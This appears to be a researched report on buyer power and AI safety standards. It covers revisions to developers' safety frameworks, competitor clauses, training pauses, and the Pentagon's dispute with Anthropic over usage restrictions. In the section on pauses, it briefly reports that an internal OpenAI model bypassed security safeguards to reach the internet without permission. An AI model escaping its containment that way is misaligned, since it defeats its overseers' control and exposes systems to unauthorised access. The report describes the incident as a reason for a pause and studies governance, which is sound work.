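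Gap went on giving advice after 2016, so the result shows that advice combined with a threat works, but doesn't show whether a threat would work alone. The result also applies only to factories near the pass mark. The data for the second period come from fewer audits than the data for the first, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. New managers had also taken over the programme, so other things may have changed. But independent auditors from a United Nations-backed programme recorded similar improvements, which makes it less likely that factories had merely learned to please Gap's inspectors.

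*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, found that the threat worked best on factories that faced many competitors or had supplied Gap for a long time. A supplier with many competitors is easy to replace, and a long-standing supplier probably has more to lose. Competition among suppliers therefore helped Gap raise standards, though it would presumably have helped just as much if Gap had wanted to lower them.

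A buyer that drops its worst suppliers may still give the others no reason to do more than meet its minimum standard. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched factory audits with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer known for its attention to working conditions. The retailer dropped factories with poor records, but it didn't give more orders to factories that improved. If anything, orders tended to grow at factories whose standards had slipped.

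### Six conditions for an upward ratchet

None of these studies follows a standard from one buyer's demand to a lasting change across a market. The evidence from Californian cities comes closest to showing that a standard can spread, and the evidence from federal contractors comes closest to showing that it can last. Together with the arithmetic, this evidence suggests that a large buyer will set off a lasting rise in standards across a market when six conditions hold. How far those conditions hold for buyers of AI is a separate question.

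1. **The buyer wants the higher standard.** This has to be true of the people who sign the contracts, not only of the department that wrote the code of conduct. A large buyer that wants fewer safeguards can use the same power to remove them.

2. **It is large enough.** The profit a supplier would lose with the buyer has to exceed the cost of complying. Several smaller buyers can reach this size by making the same demand, and a small one can pay the extra cost itself, as the US government did for airbags.

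3. **It can verify what it gets.** Suppliers will concentrate on whatever the buyer checks. Amengual and Distelhorst note that factory audits are good at finding blocked exits but poor at detecting whether workers are free to join a union, so a factory can pass while breaking that part of the code.

4. **It will punish a supplier that falls short.** The supplier must believe that it could lose orders, which requires the buyer to have somewhere else to go. A buyer that depends on one supplier can't make this threat convincingly. Miller's results suggest that punishment can sometimes be rare, at least where the change turns out to suit the supplier.

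5. **The supplier can't easily serve it separately.** Otherwise the higher standard stops at the buyer's own purchases. Skills and whole-factory changes spread most readily, and contract terms least.

6. **Meeting the requirement leads to investments that are costly to undo.** Trained staff and new methods tend to remain when the buyer leaves. A safeguard that costs money or sales every day will remain only if a law, another buyer or the supplier's other customers give it a reason to stay.

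## How have AI developers' published safety commitments changed since 2023?

A developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. Anthropic, for example, doesn't need the agreement of customers or regulators to change its policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

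Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its main promise was that the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This promise did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic repeated it as late as May 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

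Rivals soon took up the idea. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes this sort of imitation partly to competition for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei names no practice or company, and has an obvious interest in telling this story. Governments also asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit, so recruitment can't be the whole explanation.

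### What happened to the commitments when companies revised them?

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of safety frameworks for only two companies, xAI and Google, and found weakened commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) extended the comparison to every public version from the twelve developers that had a framework. Only seven had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, containing 710 commitments in all.

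Zhu checked what happened to each commitment in the next version, counting a change as material if it altered, for example, who must act, how firm the requirement was ("must" or "may"), the threshold, or the consequence. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations.

Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up research "substantially", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it kept "substantially" but dropped the doubling and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but version 2 kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation.

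By Zhu's counts, developers weakened about 43% of the commitments they already had, strengthened about 14% and left the rest materially unchanged. Weakenings therefore make up about 75% of the material changes to existing commitments, but this figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each new commitment counts as an improvement, weakenings make up only 48% of all material changes. However, a third of the new commitments come from a single revision by Meta, and without that revision the figure is 55%.

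| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
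| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts weight every commitment equally. A promise to publish another report counts as much as a promise to stop training a dangerous model, so a company could add more commitments than it removes and still end up with a much weaker framework.

Zhu mainly examined whether developers disclosed their changes. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, the reader would not. In about half of those cases, the developer named the general kind of commitment that had changed. In the rest, which made up 30% of all changes, the developer didn't mention it at all. Developers failed to announce weakenings more often than strengthenings, both overall (70% against 52%) and in seven of the eight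 revisions that came with an account. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also replaced nine documents without changing the version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

Anthropic discloses changes to its safety policy better than its rivals in one respect, because it publishes a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts for most revisions. But it published none for version 3.0, by far its largest rewrite. In its account of that rewrite, Anthropic entirely omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

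Zhu suggests that the people who write these accounts may simply be keen on what is new, and doesn't accuse anyone of hiding things. The difference between 70% and 52% is one of the less certain results in the paper. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and versions of Anthropic's model Claude did all the independent checks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, two other Claude models scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes for what had happened to a commitment, but only about 0.6 for whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667. No second person has coded the documents, and models from one family may make the same mistakes. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied, although the results are not favorable to it.

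Even perfect coding of the published commitments would measure only their text, and developers' practice can differ from it, as xAI's did when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Why did Anthropic give up its promise to stop alone?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). For each capability threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put its most demanding safeguards in the second list and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

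Anthropic's commitments have changed more for some dangers than for others. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, and expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends that developers show that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Its own plan for such models is to carry out ambitious security projects, log its AI development activity, test its models and publish the results. These steps are useful, but Anthropic can complete them all and continue training without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

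Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Firms in the racing models face the same difficulty when they stop and their rival doesn't. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for what rivals might do and didn't claim that any had already forced the rewrite. The rewrite came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the company didn't give as a reason.

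Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that people had come to think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", a commitment Anthropic couldn't back out of. On this account, Anthropic gave up less in February than it seemed to.

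That is a fair description of the old policy, but it also means that outsiders had less protection than they thought. Anthropic had earlier warned that a reckless rival might one day justify weaker safeguards, but it treated that case as an exception. In version 3.0, it made its strongest safeguards conditional from the start. After February, rivals therefore had less reason than before to expect Anthropic to hold back.

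*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI's researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting that came with it.

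Voss calls the rewrite a downgrade under competitive pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's argument also holds only if a pause by one developer would achieve very little. In Gan's model, one careful lab lowered the risk of catastrophe considerably, but the model doesn't include the influence over the industry that Anthropic fears losing.

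The argument that Anthropic acted honestly would be stronger if it had reached a threshold, found that stopping would do it too much harm, and said so. Anthropic avoided breaking its promise by changing the policy beforehand, but nobody found out whether it would have kept that promise.

### What do the competitor clauses allow and require?

The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, 2025, section 4.3) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely, in version 2.0 of its framework (2025), that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's competitor clauses, in Appendix A of its policy, instead describe when the company will hold itself to a higher standard. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models,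 those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Clause | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | A rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own |
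| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | Anthropic delays development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Anthropic matches or exceeds their safety, and delays development and release until it can |
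| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Each company decides for itself whether its clause applies. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make most decisions about risk. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report justifying it.

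OpenAI's clause limits how far its standards can fall, but the limit depends on a rival's safeguards. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, and a fourth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. If the first three all have OpenAI's clause, each may go down to just above 3. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because the more harm the fourth developer's model can do, the less difference the other three make to that risk. One careless developer could therefore lead the others to lower their standards without breaking their commitments.

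Anthropic's clauses require it to hold back if it is clearly ahead, and to be careful if every rival near the frontier is careful. The clauses are weak between these two cases. If two rivals are close behind and only one of them is careful, neither duty to delay applies, and this is also when pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

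Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every relevant rival before the second duty applies, and it warns that it will often lack this information. A rival that publishes little about its safeguards therefore makes it less likely that Anthropic has to match them.

These clauses first applied in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites an amended share prospectus, dated 10 November, which reported that Anthropic had decided it met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic either observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, largely because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

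METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times by July, just below the threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by then. Anthropic had also revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July, so the company both defines the threshold and judges whether it has been crossed.

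Under the promise in version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards to continue. Under version 3.4, it has to delay only if one of the competitor clauses applies. One clause requires Anthropic to show that no rival will soon have a similar model, which it probably can't do because OpenAI is training very capable models of its own. The other requires evidence about the safeguards of every relevant rival. So the competitor clauses probably didn't require Anthropic to stop the first time it reached its most important threshold.

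### Why do rules change just as they start to matter?

Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It responded to the missed deadline by giving itself more time, extending the interval to six months. The delay hardly mattered, and the company had a sensible reason for the change, since frequent deadlines produced rushed tests.

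In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders on its own staff. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mostly from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, and much less from the few employees able to steal the model.

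On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. In August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework, on the same day it announced a pause in training that the framework had required, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical.

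Companies may make these last-minute changes because they discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, or because that is when the rule first costs them money. If discovering faults were the whole explanation, some of the changes should have made the rules stricter. Anthropic's three last-minute changes all gave it more freedom, though it has tightened its policy at other times, for example in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Three cases from one company are too few to settle the matter, but OpenAI's new text will provide a useful fourth case.

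### When did developers raise their standards or stop?

Developers have often strengthened their safeguards in practice while weakening their written commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it planned for more dangerous models: tighter checks on who gets access, filters that read questions and answers as they appear, later monitoring of conversations, and quick fixes when someone gets around the filters. It activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk and activated the safeguards it had set for that level.

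OpenAI may have acted independently rather than copying Anthropic in a race to the top. Both companies had written their thresholds beforehand, and their models reached similar abilities within a few months of each other. Either way, the thresholds triggered safeguards as intended, and those safeguards have remained in place. When Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments in February, it kept its promise to maintain the safeguards regardless of what rivals do, even though Amodei has described strong biological safeguards as very costly to the business.

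The clearest case of a written rule stopping work is OpenAI's August 2026 pause over its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity after further tests. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

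The threshold may not be the only reason for the pause. OpenAI announced it after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said Astra hadn't been involved and the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had underscored the urgency.

Anthropic didn't match the pause. It argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might justify one, Axios reported. But both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, which gives them time to find problems before the public gets access.

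In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It paused this time because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Anthropic's own pause, announced on 30 November, covered training as well as releases. Lotz reports that the company put off pre-training its next model, the longest stage of building one, until at least January. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks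 a speed limit*, reports that the delay lasts six weeks, during which more than 100 staff move to safety work.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay, Nolan reports, although the delay was a serious one in a business that releases models every few months. Investors may have thought it would cost little or would prevent something worse. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors didn't obviously punish the company for slowing down.

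Nothing in Anthropic's policy clearly required this pause. In February it had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but nine months later it paused anyway. This is good evidence that a developer can weaken its written commitments and still act carefully. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and because it made no promise about what must happen first, outsiders will have little basis for saying it resumed too soon.

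### Is this unravelling?

Anthropic loosened many of its commitments in October 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in 2025, and Anthropic then dropped its central promise because of what rivals might do. Each revision could have prompted the next, but the reasons the companies gave don't link them. Anthropic didn't blame any particular rival's revision, and OpenAI said it planned a rewrite because its document was old.

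On the whole, the 2026 revisions look no worse than the earlier ones, which suggests that Anthropic's rewrite didn't lead other companies to weaken their commitments. By Zhu's figures, weakenings made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in those since. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments in 2026 than they weakened, while Microsoft, xAI and the Korean company Naver did the reverse. But each period has only six revisions, and some of those in 2026 may have come before Anthropic's. New legal duties that began in January gave companies another reason to revise.

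This record looks more like developers adjusting separately under similar pressures than like unravelling. All of them were competing, and all were finding their early rules hard to apply. But a developer that lowers its standard because it expects its rivals to be careless has still been influenced by competition, even if those rivals never become careless.

Anthropic has also shifted from promises to reporting. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must say so if it considers a model's risk high in absolute terms, even when rivals' models are just as risky. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but targets it publicly grades itself against. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI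 agents and how it divides its computing power.

Publishing a goal can lead a developer to act on it. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of its reward programmes, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It has also set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic chose these goals and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them.

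A report restrains a developer only if someone who reads it can act on it. METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead. By contrast, when a developer promises to stop at a threshold, employees, rivals and the public know in advance what should happen and can easily spot a broken promise.

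OpenAI still had such a promise when Astra reached the Critical level. If OpenAI drops it in the rewritten framework and cites Anthropic's change as a reason, that would be the first well-documented case of one developer weakening its commitments because another had. If OpenAI keeps the promise after two pauses that set it back, it will be harder for Anthropic to defend its argument that no developer can make one without doing itself too much harm.

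## What happened when the US military demanded fewer limits on AI models?

Anthropic's usage restrictions, unlike its safety framework, require customers' agreement, and in early 2026 the US military stopped agreeing to them. The military put its demand for fewer limits in writing, set a deadline and wanted the same term from Anthropic's rivals, so the dispute is a fairly clear test of how much a large buyer can change a standard it dislikes.

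In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", as Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

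Anthropic was ahead of the other three. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Anthropic set looser rules for these customers than for the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for instance, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), those two bans were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

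### From a contract to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

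Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account that the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

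Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. On 3 March he signed the formal designation, relying on two laws.

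But the negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. On 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful operations?

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. On this view, a company that can forbid a lawful operation has a veto that no voter gave it. A commander who relies on an AI model also has to know that it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over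 lawful uses.

The Pentagon could point to several incidents to support its demand. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

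Amodei replied, in part, that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could cause a sudden shutdown. Once the Pentagon is running a model, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

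Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, so a use can be lawful and still be dangerous. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* adds that what counts as lawful depends on classified interpretations and the executive branch's discretion. Once a model is part of the military's classified work, its supplier has no practical way to check whether the military is staying within the law.

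That last point is a good argument against relying on an "any lawful use" term, but it also weakens the case for Anthropic's bans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to obey them, much as a rival depends on it to obey the law. A specific ban still helps because it gives military lawyers a clearer rule than "lawful" and makes a breach easier to recognise if anyone reports it. But the two sides probably disagreed more about who should decide how Claude could be used than about what Claude would actually do.

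### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as the two laws required. It went before Lin in San Francisco to challenge the designation under section 3252, a procurement law that Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

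Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The record didn't show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, for example. The Pentagon's own rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had written the assessment while negotiating the contract.

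Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo, Michael had complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin accepted, though, that the Pentagon can choose whichever supplier it likes.

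The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" to mean arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, whatever its motive.

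Katsas also accepted the Pentagon's practical worry that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called this a "deeply sobering prospect". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions also apply to every rival's model.

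The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But Lin found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If Lin is right, a developer might keep a restriction with little penalty as long as it argues in private. On the majority's view, a private refusal could bring the same penalty Anthropic received.

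Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions that the government dislikes. She also said that under the ruling, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as Bot Mutiny quotes her.

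CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar criticism, though it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The concern is serious for every developer because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could threaten any of them with much more than the loss of a contract.

| Measure | What it did | Position in November 2026 |
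|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | In force, with a request for a rehearing |

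Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

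The Pentagon has shown no sign of backing down. In early September, after Lin's judgment but before the appeals court ruled, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### What did the rivals accept?

xAI reportedly signed an agreement in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum that let the military use its Grok model in classified settings without restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut off Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said the agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI and the Pentagon also spoke of a "safety layer". In a memo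 to his staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was hardly a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

Drawing on The Intercept's documents, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in an updated contract that asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". This goes further than an "any lawful use" term, which only gives the customer permission. A model can still refuse a permitted task because its developer trained it to. To lower the refusal rate, the developer has to change the model or the filters around it.

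OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract doesn't include it. The records leave some doubt about this account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the one signed, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of the update on 6 February.

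If OpenAI's account is true, it refused a military request to weaken safeguards at least three weeks before Anthropic was blacklisted, and apparently faced no penalty. It refused in private, which fits Lin's view that publicity led to Anthropic's punishment. But OpenAI and Anthropic refused different terms, and the Pentagon may have cared less about the one OpenAI refused.

Less is known about Google. It signed one of the July 2025 contracts, and it was one of the companies Hegseth threatened to turn to if Anthropic refused. By September, The Intercept had obtained only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

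Hegseth's January order came first, so the sequence of events doesn't look like unravelling. OpenAI signed its updated contract in early February and xAI reportedly signed later that month, both before Anthropic's public refusal. Each was responding to the same buyer, and the documents contain no sign that either was copying the other.

Competition also made Hegseth's threat believable. Claude had been the only model built into the military's classified systems, according to Just Security, but OpenAI and xAI gave the Pentagon alternatives. Just Security had urged OpenAI and Google to refuse alongside Anthropic, arguing that the small number of frontier models gives developers leverage only if they act together. Some employees of both companies supported Anthropic in a brief they filed with the appeals court in a personal capacity.

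### Did the looser terms reach other customers?

There is little sign that the military's demands loosened the limits on commercial models. Anthropic already had separate rules and models for national security work, so it could loosen one set of rules without changing the other. In the commercial version of Claude, filters check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score for each request. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't affect what the model does. The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a special version.

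Some government customers need their own version of a model because the commercial one refuses some of their requests. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, and nobody has suggested that it loosened the public's version to do so. This kind of access is also easier to defend than the Pentagon's demand, since a public health agency has obvious reasons to ask about diseases.

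Hegseth's January order applied only to Pentagon contracts. Civilian agencies felt the dispute over war and surveillance mainly through Trump's order, which cut them off from Claude. The General Services Administration, which had agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov across all three branches of government, suspended it on its AI platform. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Anthropic, and part of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders. Yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that, apart from the talks over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance.

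Hegseth's broadest measure was an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He was trying to use their spending as leverage alongside the Pentagon's own, which would have given the Pentagon the bargaining power of a much larger customer without its buying anything more. Lin ruled that he had no authority to issue the order.

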